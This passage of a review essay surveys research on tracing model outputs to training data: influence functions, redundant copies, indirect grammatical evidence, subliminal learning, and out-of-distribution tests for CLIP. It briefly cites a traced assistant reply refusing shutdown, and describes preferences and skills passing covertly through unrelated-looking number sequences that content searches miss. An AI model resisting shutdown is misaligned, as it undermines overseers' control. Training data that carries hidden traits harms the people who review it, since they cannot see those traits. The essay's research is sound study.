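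An analyst still has to search for the items that belong to the group. Suppose the search finds 90 of the 100 copies, which would be excellent recall for paraphrases. Deleting those 90 leaves 10 supporting copies and one contrary item, so the probability only falls to 10/11, or 0.91. The analyst might well report that the answer persists without its sources, even though 10 of them remain.

To test redundancy directly, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as the fixed value that a made-up function returns. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact, N, and measured what share of a fact's N documents were among the N highest-scoring documents.

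With one document per fact, this share was about 0.9 for TRAK, a forerunner of TrackStar, and 0.70 for EK-FAC. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's share fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods did poorly throughout. Adding documents that copied the question's format but described a different function reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, kept working well. The test suits BM25 because each invented function has a unique name.

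Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. Under the usual training loss, the gradient for a word shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If p is 99% for the word that states the fact, that word's gradient has a hundredth of the weight it would have without this factor, and the document's score mostly reflects its other words. Repeating a fact in training would tend to raise p, which may be one reason recall fell as N rose.

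Taking out the factor of 1 − p and averaging only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document helped a lot. Together, the two changes raised the share from 0.01 to 1.00 for gradient similarity with 50 documents per fact and distracting documents present. Changing the loss also helped in a retraining test. On a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8% with the old loss and 40% with the new one.

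These fixes make it easier to find the members of a group, but in the counting model, deleting any one member still has almost no effect. The experiments also cover only single-token answers, and with real data nobody knows in advance how many words per document to keep.

### TrackStar against keyword search

Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and to all 160 billion tokens of its training text. They compared the passages that TrackStar and BM25 retrieved for about 5,400 facts, such as the country a college is in.

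| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first such passage | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Gain in the answer's probability after one training step | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first passage retrieved states the fact, ½ if the second is the first to do so, and so on. For the last row, the researchers took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a retrieved passage, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on the passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the correct answer more.

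The last row may not show where the model got its knowledge, because it measures how much the finished model can still learn from a passage, which is the sensitivity that Wei and colleagues describe. TrackStar also computes its scores from the finished model's gradients, so the test favours it. In a separate comparison on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the facts raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose. This may be because a model that already knows a fact has little left to learn from another statement of it.

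Facts that appear very often in the corpus can be among the harder ones to trace. For facts that occur at least 10,000 times, a smaller share of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact than for moderately common facts. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to badly formed questions and partly to saturation, meaning that the model learned these facts early and their gradients had since faded.

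Small tests can also be very misleading. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when it searched for the right sentences among 300 distractors per question, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

### A negative result from 2024

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 benign ones. They then took harmful answers from the models and checked how often the top-ranked training example was one of the 20. Picking at random would be right 8% of the time. Three influence methods were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time for Llama 2 and 10% to 21% for Mistral. Simply comparing the models' internal representations of the texts was right at least 96% of the time for both.

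This was a fair warning about the methods of the time, but the researchers assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential ones for each answer and did not check by deleting individual examples and retraining. Comparing representations can easily distinguish a harmful request from a recipe or a statistics lesson, whether or not a particular example caused the answer. A similar comparison did badly throughout the experiments by Yu and colleagues, where the task was to find the documents behind one specific fact.

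Li and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that changes in parameters do not necessarily produce matching changes in behaviour. The first two reasons overlap with what Bae and colleagues had found in smaller networks. But Bae and colleagues were less critical, and thought the estimates could still be useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples.

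### Deleting a property and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues built a test that uses retraining to check where a model learned something. They split a corpus into sentences with and without a certain property, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. They took the cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence methods could find the sentences left out of the second model's training data.

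The models had the GPT-2 design, and the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Four of the properties were grammatical, and the models had to prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical wrong one:

- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity words: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
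- Wh-questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

To find the relevant training sentences, the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the correct one, and ranked the sentences by the difference. The table shows the models' accuracy (guessing gives 50%) and the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property.

| Property | Accuracy with / without the sentences | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
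|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% / 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity | 86.0% / 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There" quantifiers | 98.1% / 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-questions | 58.7% / 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four tests. The paper calls gradient similarity consistently the weakest method, but TrackStar did much worse than gradient similarity on wh-questions. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, where matching the word "himself" is enough, and about the same as K-FAC on wh-questions. It did worse than K-FAC on the other two tests.

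Some apparent mistakes are reasonable. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it can still help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The filters were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences, the filter for wh-questions found only 62% of the real cases, and 62% of its matches were correct. The filter for "there" quantifiers missed 22%, which may be why the model trained without those sentences still scored 91.3%.

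When K-FAC did find relevant sentences, they were usually very close matches. For reflexives, 96% of them contained the same reflexive word as the test sentence, so the method seldom found examples of the same rule with a different word. The ranking also subtracted each training sentence's influence on a matching incorrect sentence, and without this step the results for reflexives and negative polarity words were much worse. An analyst tracing an ordinary output does not usually have a matching incorrect version to use.

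The experiments with facts gave less clear results. The researchers started with a benchmark of 7,731 facts and kept those whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together in at least ten training sentences. A model got credit for a fact only if it picked the right answer under three phrasings. The researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities of a fact the full model knew, and for less common entities they also deleted sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on the openly licensed corpus, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

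TrackStar did best, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences mentioned both entities on the first corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. That is still far better than chance, because very few of the candidate sentences mention both. BM25 did worse, mostly because of the subtraction, so its result is weak evidence against the results from Chang and colleagues. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after subtracting, keyword search gives a high score to any sentence that mentions France. BM25 improved a great deal when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

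The evidence about which outputs depended on which training data is also weaker for facts. On Wikipedia, the model lost 261 facts after the deletion but gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, with Warsaw gone from the text, the model can answer "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital. The two models also saw their data in a different order, and the researchers used only one random seed. Some of the 261 losses may therefore reflect variation between training runs and have little to do with the deleted sentences.

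The model trained on the reduced corpus still got another 398 facts right, about 60% of those the full Wikipedia model knew. A search of that corpus for sentences mentioning both entities would find few or none for these facts. The matching may have missed some unusual names, and the sentences about very common entities stayed in, so the model could have learned these facts from the remaining sentences or inferred them from related facts. In the full Wikipedia corpus, 66% of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Many were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because rescaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

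## Training data that influences an output without resembling it

Training data can influence an output without resembling it. Suppose a model has to find the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8). It may have learned the method from a short computer program that calculates slopes, even if the program contains none of those numbers. A table of football scores may contain all four numbers and contribute nothing to the answer. A search of the training data for similar text could return the table and miss the program.

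In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* traced model outputs to the training passages that most influenced them. One output was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and expresses a wish to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news report about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model studied, with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few tokens with the reply but had a similar theme. In one, a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. In another, a man is close to death in a desert.

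The paper also found that influence fell to nearly zero when the key phrases in a passage came in the reverse order, even though a measure of resemblance that compares word sets would give both orders the same score.

These findings are only an early indication. The researchers searched only a fraction of the training corpus and none of the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuning had shaped the assistant that gave the reply. People also easily see a common theme in two passages once they know a method has paired them.

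### Documents that show a procedure

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same approach to test whether models answer mathematical questions by retrieving stored answers. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model got 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated slopes. The researchers chose types of problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time.

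They then took 5 million 512-token documents from the pre-training data and estimated how much each one influenced each answer, including its written working. They searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the hits by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps were spread over several documents, such as "7 − 4 = 3" in one and "3 × 7 = 21" in another.

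| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning answers found in the top 500 documents | 2 | 0 |
| Slope questions with a slope procedure in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The slope procedures came from 20 documents. Seven implemented the calculation in code, such as a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), and 13 gave the formula. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type, even though the numbers in the questions differed. Influence scores for different factual questions, however, were mostly uncorrelated.

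Similar wording could have produced the correlation, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, although the layout of the working accounted for some of it. They conclude that the models' approach is "unlike retrieval" and combines procedures from many documents.

The experiment gives good evidence that documents can matter without containing the answer. It gives weaker evidence that stored answers do not matter, partly because the sample contained few of them. In a keyword search of part of the sample, the researchers found intermediate steps outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three steps in total.

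The arithmetic steps may also rank low because influence functions tend to give low scores to individual copies of common, predictable statements, and "7 − 4 = 3" must appear on a huge number of pages. The year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, the answer to one of the factual questions, presumably appears on far fewer. Influence functions might therefore rank stored facts high and stored sums low even if the model retrieved both in the same way.

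Ruis and colleagues themselves point out that the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. The 5 million sampled documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens. If the whole corpus had a trillion tokens, the sample would cover 0.25% of it and would have a 78% chance of missing an answer that occurred in 100 scattered documents. The researchers reasonably think it unlikely that models learn elementary arithmetic from rare documents. But if the relevant sums are common, redundant copies become a more serious problem. The analysis also leaves out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned models generated the answers.

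Even if the researchers are right about how the models work, the training data may contain semantic duplicates of the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a more general version of a question as a duplicate. A function that returns the slope for any two points is a more general version of every slope question, so by their standard all 20 slope questions have a duplicate in the sample.

One can accurately describe the same result as a model applying a general method to new numbers or as a model whose training data contained the solution. The models generalized across numbers, and perhaps from code to working in English, but they did not have to discover how to calculate a slope. Ruis and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, since they found that procedures carried over only within one type of problem.

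### Learning grammar from related sentences

Linguists are particularly interested in experiments that delete training data and retrain the model, because people can judge sentences of a kind they have rarely or never heard.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" comes before a plural noun. They trained small language models on a corpus of 100 million tokens and tested whether the models preferred the correct phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Models trained on the full corpus were right 70% of the time. The researchers then deleted all 2,448 examples they could detect and trained new models, which were still right 47% of the time.

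The paper calculates chance performance as 6.25%, the probability of winning four independent coin tosses. Arguably, a fairer baseline is 20%, which is how often a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first. The observed 47% is well above both. Missed examples are unlikely to explain the result, because the detector caught 17 of 18 examples in a hand-checked set, and the results hardly changed when the researchers added 300 phrases with a scrambled word order to the corpus.

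Misra and Mahowald also deleted other constructions to find out what the models had learned from. When they removed phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "six months is a long time", which treat a plural quantity as a single unit, the models assigned a clearly lower probability to the unseen construction. Removing a larger amount of random text had less effect.

Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they differ from the target by only one word. There were about 16,000 of these phrases and about 63,000 of the other phrases, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, a search for the nearest wording would have ranked the phrases that hardly mattered first.

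Other researchers have tested deletion on a wider range of grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports generally small losses across many constructions from BLiMP, a benchmark of paired correct and incorrect sentences. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), the effect of deletion varied by construction and model, and accuracy sometimes went up.

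These experiments show that the remaining text contains useful evidence, but not what that evidence is. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to look for it. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contained it, then identified the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of a Wikipedia corpus. They deleted those 60,000, trained a new model and compared it with a model trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

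Deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting them also reduced accuracy more than deleting the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test, as ranked by BM25. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did. But they were much more likely to share parts of its grammatical structure, at a median of 4.7 times the random rate for the 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure this.

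Some of this evidence is less indirect than the name suggests. One test sentence was "Raymond is selling this sketch", paired with an incorrect version containing "this sketches". An influential training sentence for it was "It is not positioned to compete with those products." Both follow the rule that "this" and "those" must agree with their noun. The training sentence passed the filter because, for this phenomenon, the filter covered only nouns on the benchmark's own list. The largest losses also tended to come from phenomena that the models had barely learned. Because the direct examples stayed in the corpus, the experiment shows that the other sentences help, but not that they would be enough alone.

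Indirect evidence does not always work. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, inserted sentences with invented words into the training data and tested whether a small model could use those words correctly. To teach it that a made-up name was feminine, for example, they used three kinds of sentence:

- The test sentence itself, "[name] has devoted herself".
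- A sentence with the same structure, "[name] is painting herself".
- A sentence with a different structure, "[name] judges her work".

The model generally learned from the test sentence itself. It also learned from sentences with the same structure but different words for four of seven phenomena, though more slowly. It rarely learned from sentences with a different structure, even after 100 examples.

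This result is compatible with the successful deletion experiments. Misra and Mahowald's models were trained on tens of thousands of related phrases built from familiar words, while Oba and colleagues' model was trained on at most 100 sentences about a new, invented word. The invented words also lacked a plural ending. When the researchers added one, accuracy on two kinds of agreement rose above 80% before any training on the words. What a model can learn from indirect evidence therefore depends on how much of it there is and on what the model has already learned. Indirect evidence also has limits in larger corpora. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, accuracy on reflexives fell to chance after deletion, perhaps because the filter removed most uses of words such as "himself".

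### Number sequences that transmit a preference

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the training data appears to be unrelated to the output, unlike the slope programs and the related sentences.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for subliminal learning. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of its input) that tells it to love cats, and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard replies that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts as the same model but never receives the instruction about cats. After training, it often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

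*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector makes the model favour cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way that means nothing to a reader. Training the student to predict those numbers gives it a similar vector, and therefore a preference for cats.

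Several interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without the instruction, the student did acquire the preference. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the effect. Preferences did not transfer for animals for which the vector had no effect on the model's stated preferences, such as frogs and giraffes.

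The account also explains why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, because another model represents cats differently. The same list of numbers can therefore influence one model and leave another almost unchanged. A similarity score depends only on the two texts being compared, so it cannot reflect this difference.

### Does the effect depend on the fine-tuning method?

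Many experiments on subliminal learning use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights without this limit.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weaker at low and high ones, and absent under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of traits under full fine-tuning.

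In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trace part of this pattern to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

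Full fine-tuning did transfer the preference strongly once there were 500,000 different sequences. Repeating a smaller set many times worked less well. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorize each sequence separately. With more examples or tighter limits, a single shift towards the teacher's preference becomes the simpler way to fit them all.

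Because the effect occurs under full fine-tuning, it cannot be an artifact of LoRA. But the fragility that Nief and colleagues describe is still partly real. Feng and colleagues report each method at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. This is the right way to find out whether the effect can occur, but it overstates how often ordinary training would produce it. They also tested students with the system prompt used in training, so their results do not contradict the finding about prompts. The effect also needs a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

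### Skills as well as preferences

Other experiments have transferred more complex biases than a preference for cats. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector for the teacher directly, which let them transfer biases that take several words to express.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred a skill from one model to another. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and excluded any text about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. When the researchers limited the training of both models to the attention layers, the student reached 59.8%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

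The choice of teacher improved the student's letter counting, even though the student's fine-tuning data contained no letter-counting exercises. Someone who searched that data might conclude that general practice with instructions had improved the skill, but the control student rules out that explanation.

The student could already count letters to some extent, so Dubiński and colleagues also had it predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task it could not have seen before. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student achieved this only when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position. When it trained on the teacher's written text alone, its predictions explained none of the variation. A search of the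 text would therefore miss the information the student needed, which was in the probabilities.

Students can even learn a preference that contradicts their teacher's instructions. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic but not the attitude. An image generator also drew cats more often when the researchers used the cat students to interpret its prompts.

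### Finding a source that looks unrelated

How well a search finds such sources depends on what the analyst knows to look for. An embedding search with a judge could find the slope programs if the judge accepted a shared method as a match. A search by grammatical structure could find "a few days", but only if the analyst already suspected that such phrases help with "a beautiful five days".

A search based on content finds essentially none of the number sequences at any useful threshold, so an empty result doesn't change the probability that the output has such a source. An empty result is still evidence against copying, but it doesn't show that the output would have been the same without some particular set of training data.

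Data attribution should be better suited to this problem because it does not depend on resemblance. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested it on three models with three animals each. In one model, the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to produce the full preference for dogs. The ranking worked less well for elephants in the same model, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Ranking entire number sequences rather than tokens was even less reliable, and in one model it was close to useless for two of the three animals.

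A different method usually did better at picking out individual tokens. It looks for the positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. But it requires access to those other teachers, so an analyst who does not know what trait to expect may be unable to use it.

Analysts can also examine the model instead of the data. Amjith and colleagues looked at how fine-tuning had changed a student's weights and identified the words those changes made more likely. This revealed the trait of nearly every student, including traits that did not show up in generated images. An analyst can use this method to learn that fine-tuning has given a model a preference for cats, but not which training items were responsible.

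## What distance from the training data says about out-of-distribution generalization

Even a perfect search can establish only that the training corpus contains nothing close to a test item. People often go further and call the item out-of-distribution (OOD), which can mean three different things:

- No similar training item exists.
- The item is improbable under the distribution that produced the training data.
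- The item comes from a different domain, such as sketches instead of photographs, or follows a different rule.

Addition problems show that distance from the training data can be a poor guide to whether a problem is out of distribution. Suppose a model trains on a million problems, all but one of which add two random ten-digit numbers. The remaining one adds two 30-digit numbers.

| Test problem | Similar training item? | Typical of the training data? | Same rule? |
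|---|---|---|---|
| New pair of random ten-digit numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| The 30-digit problem with one digit changed | Yes | No | Yes |
| A ten-digit training problem, now in base nine | Yes | Yes | No |

The two numbers in the new ten-digit problem have 20 digits in total, and even the closest of the million training problems will usually match only 10 or 11 of them, but the problem is still an ordinary draw from the training distribution. Any particular pair of ten-digit numbers is rare, so "improbable" has to mean much less probable than a typical training item. The altered 30-digit problem is very unusual, but a model could get close to the right answer by repeating the answer it stored for the original problem.

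In base nine, 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89, but you can't tell from the digits which base is meant. A fair test has to state the base, which makes the whole prompt less typical of the training data.

### Almost every new point lies outside the convex hull

Some researchers say a test item goes beyond the training data if it lies outside the data's convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By this definition, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. Many people assume that models do well when they interpolate and badly when they extrapolate.

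Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with realistic data almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. A point is outside the hull if some weighted sum of its coordinates is higher than for every training point. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 coordinates, one for each colour of each pixel, so a new picture can fall outside the hull in a huge number of ways.

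One theorem concerns points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points goes to zero unless the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

Embeddings have the same problem. Balestriero and colleagues embedded ImageNet pictures with a trained network and kept only some of the 512 numbers in each embedding. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test pictures were inside the convex hull of a million training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

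Those were ordinary test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, so lying outside the hull cannot show that an input is OOD in any stronger sense. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point about data that varies in many independent ways. The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. With fewer training points than dimensions, the hull is flat, like a triangle in a room, and a new point almost never lands in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the test useless in that case.

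An image can also be outside the hull despite being a near-duplicate of a training image, or inside it despite resembling none of them. Slightly brightening one pixel of a training image puts the image outside the hull if that pixel is then brighter than it is in every training image. The average of all training images is always inside the hull, but it is a grey blur.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate all the time and that this is a weak indicator of how well they generalize. Extrapolation in their sense is therefore not an impressive achievement.

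In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the claim that neural networks extrapolate. He studied networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that he could compress the 128 activations of their last hidden layer to eight numbers, or even four, while preserving accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

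The two results are compatible because the hull depends on the coordinates. If two training points lie on a circle at 10° and 30°, a test point at 20° is between them in angle. But in the plane, the hull of the training points is the straight line segment joining them, and the test point is not on it. Balestriero and colleagues warn that compressing data can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot would answer that the network's decisions depend on the compressed coordinates.

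He also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than whether a point lay inside their convex hull, especially in the best networks. Distance from the training data may therefore matter even if being inside the hull does not.

### Deleting the closest images

CLIP learns from captioned images to place each image near its caption, and can classify an image by finding the class name closest to it. It does well on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings that researchers designed as an out-of-distribution test for models trained on ImageNet's photographs. But CLIP's training data comes from the web, which contains many drawings.

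In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether similar training images explain CLIP's accuracy on sketches. They measured similarity with CLIP embeddings and found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Recognizing those sketches could account for at most 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. Looser resemblance seemed to matter much more. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the most similar training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate.

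This correlation does not show that the neighbours caused the success. A clear drawing of a common animal may be easy to recognize and also have many lookalikes on the web. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP after deleting some of its training images. Deleting 50 to 150 million of the images most similar to the test set reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. But deletions this large also remove many images that are not close matches.

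In a more precise experiment, the researchers added ImageNet's training photographs to a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was. Each test image was then as far from its nearest neighbour in the remaining data as it was in ImageNet alone. They did this for six test sets separately and then for all six together. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained models in percent.

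| Test set | Images deleted for this set | Before deletion | After deletion for this set | After deletion for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 377,340 | 68.66 | 68.62 | 68.05 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21 | 44.78 | 44.12 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 138,852 | 23.33 | 22.99 | 22.15 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and the like) | 5,735,749 | 72.90 | 69.48 | 67.88 |
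| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 274,325 | 59.70 | 59.84 | 58.61 |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints) | 266,025 | 43.99 | 43.73 | 44.39 |

Accuracy fell by about 5 points on sketches and 3 points on ImageNet-R, and hardly changed elsewhere. Close matches therefore helped, but most of the performance did not depend on them.

Given the usual relationship between accuracy on photographs and on sketches, the researchers would expect a model trained only on ImageNet to get roughly 14% of the sketches right if it matched the retrained CLIP's accuracy on photographs. CLIP got 44.78% right, although each sketch was as similar to its nearest neighbour in CLIP's training set as to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet. So similarity to the nearest training item can predict which sketches a model will recognize, but not how well two models with different training data will do.

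Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a single embedding to choose which images to delete, so images that a person would consider similar to the test images may have remained. They also point out that many sketches of other objects remained. For a test sketch of a dog, they had deleted the closest sketches of dogs, but CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from drawings of cats and what dogs look like from photographs. They therefore did not claim to have measured OOD performance, which would require deleting every sketch.

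### Deleting a whole visual domain

Several of the same researchers attempted this a year later. Their paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), divided images into natural ones, which preserve fine textures, and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled 19,000 random web images and 12,000 test-set images by hand, then trained classifiers on part of the web sample to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the earlier study's pruned dataset, or more than 11 million images, were renditions.

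They then assembled 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on them. For comparison, they trained other CLIP models on the same number of images with renditions included. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data (57 million images each) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
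| 13 million replaced with renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random web images | 36.99 | 39.58 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as CLIP trained on random web images, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The relative loss on renditions was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The random web images included only about 5 million to 8 million clear renditions, so CLIP does not need a large share of renditions in its training data to be more accurate on them.

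Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". They have good evidence that much of the earlier performance on renditions did not come from generalizing to a new domain, but "illusion" is too strong a word for all of it. Guessing among hundreds of classes would give less than 1%, so 17.81% shows substantial transfer from natural images. The researchers also found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

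Some of the 17.81% may still come from renditions that the classifier missed, so the true transfer could be smaller than measured. On a held-out sample, 95% of the images the classifier labelled natural were natural. If that rate holds for the whole collection, nearly 3 million of the 57 million images are renditions or ambiguous cases.

The two studies reach different conclusions because they removed different images from the training data. When close matches are removed, CLIP can still recognize most test images, so it mostly does not need to have seen a very similar drawing of a dog to recognize a new one. It does need some drawings in its training data to perform well, as the study that removed renditions shows. A model that recognizes new sketches after training on other sketches has generalized within a domain, much as the models with shallow gains generalized within a benchmark.

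A nearest-neighbour search cannot distinguish a dataset that only lacks close matches to a test image from one that lacks the image's whole domain. The closest match for a sketch of a dog might be an equally distant photograph in two datasets, even if one of them also contains millions of drawings of other things. Before calling the sketch out-of-distribution, an analyst has to check whether the training data contains drawings of any kind, and a classifier that detects drawings is more useful for this than a search for similar dogs.

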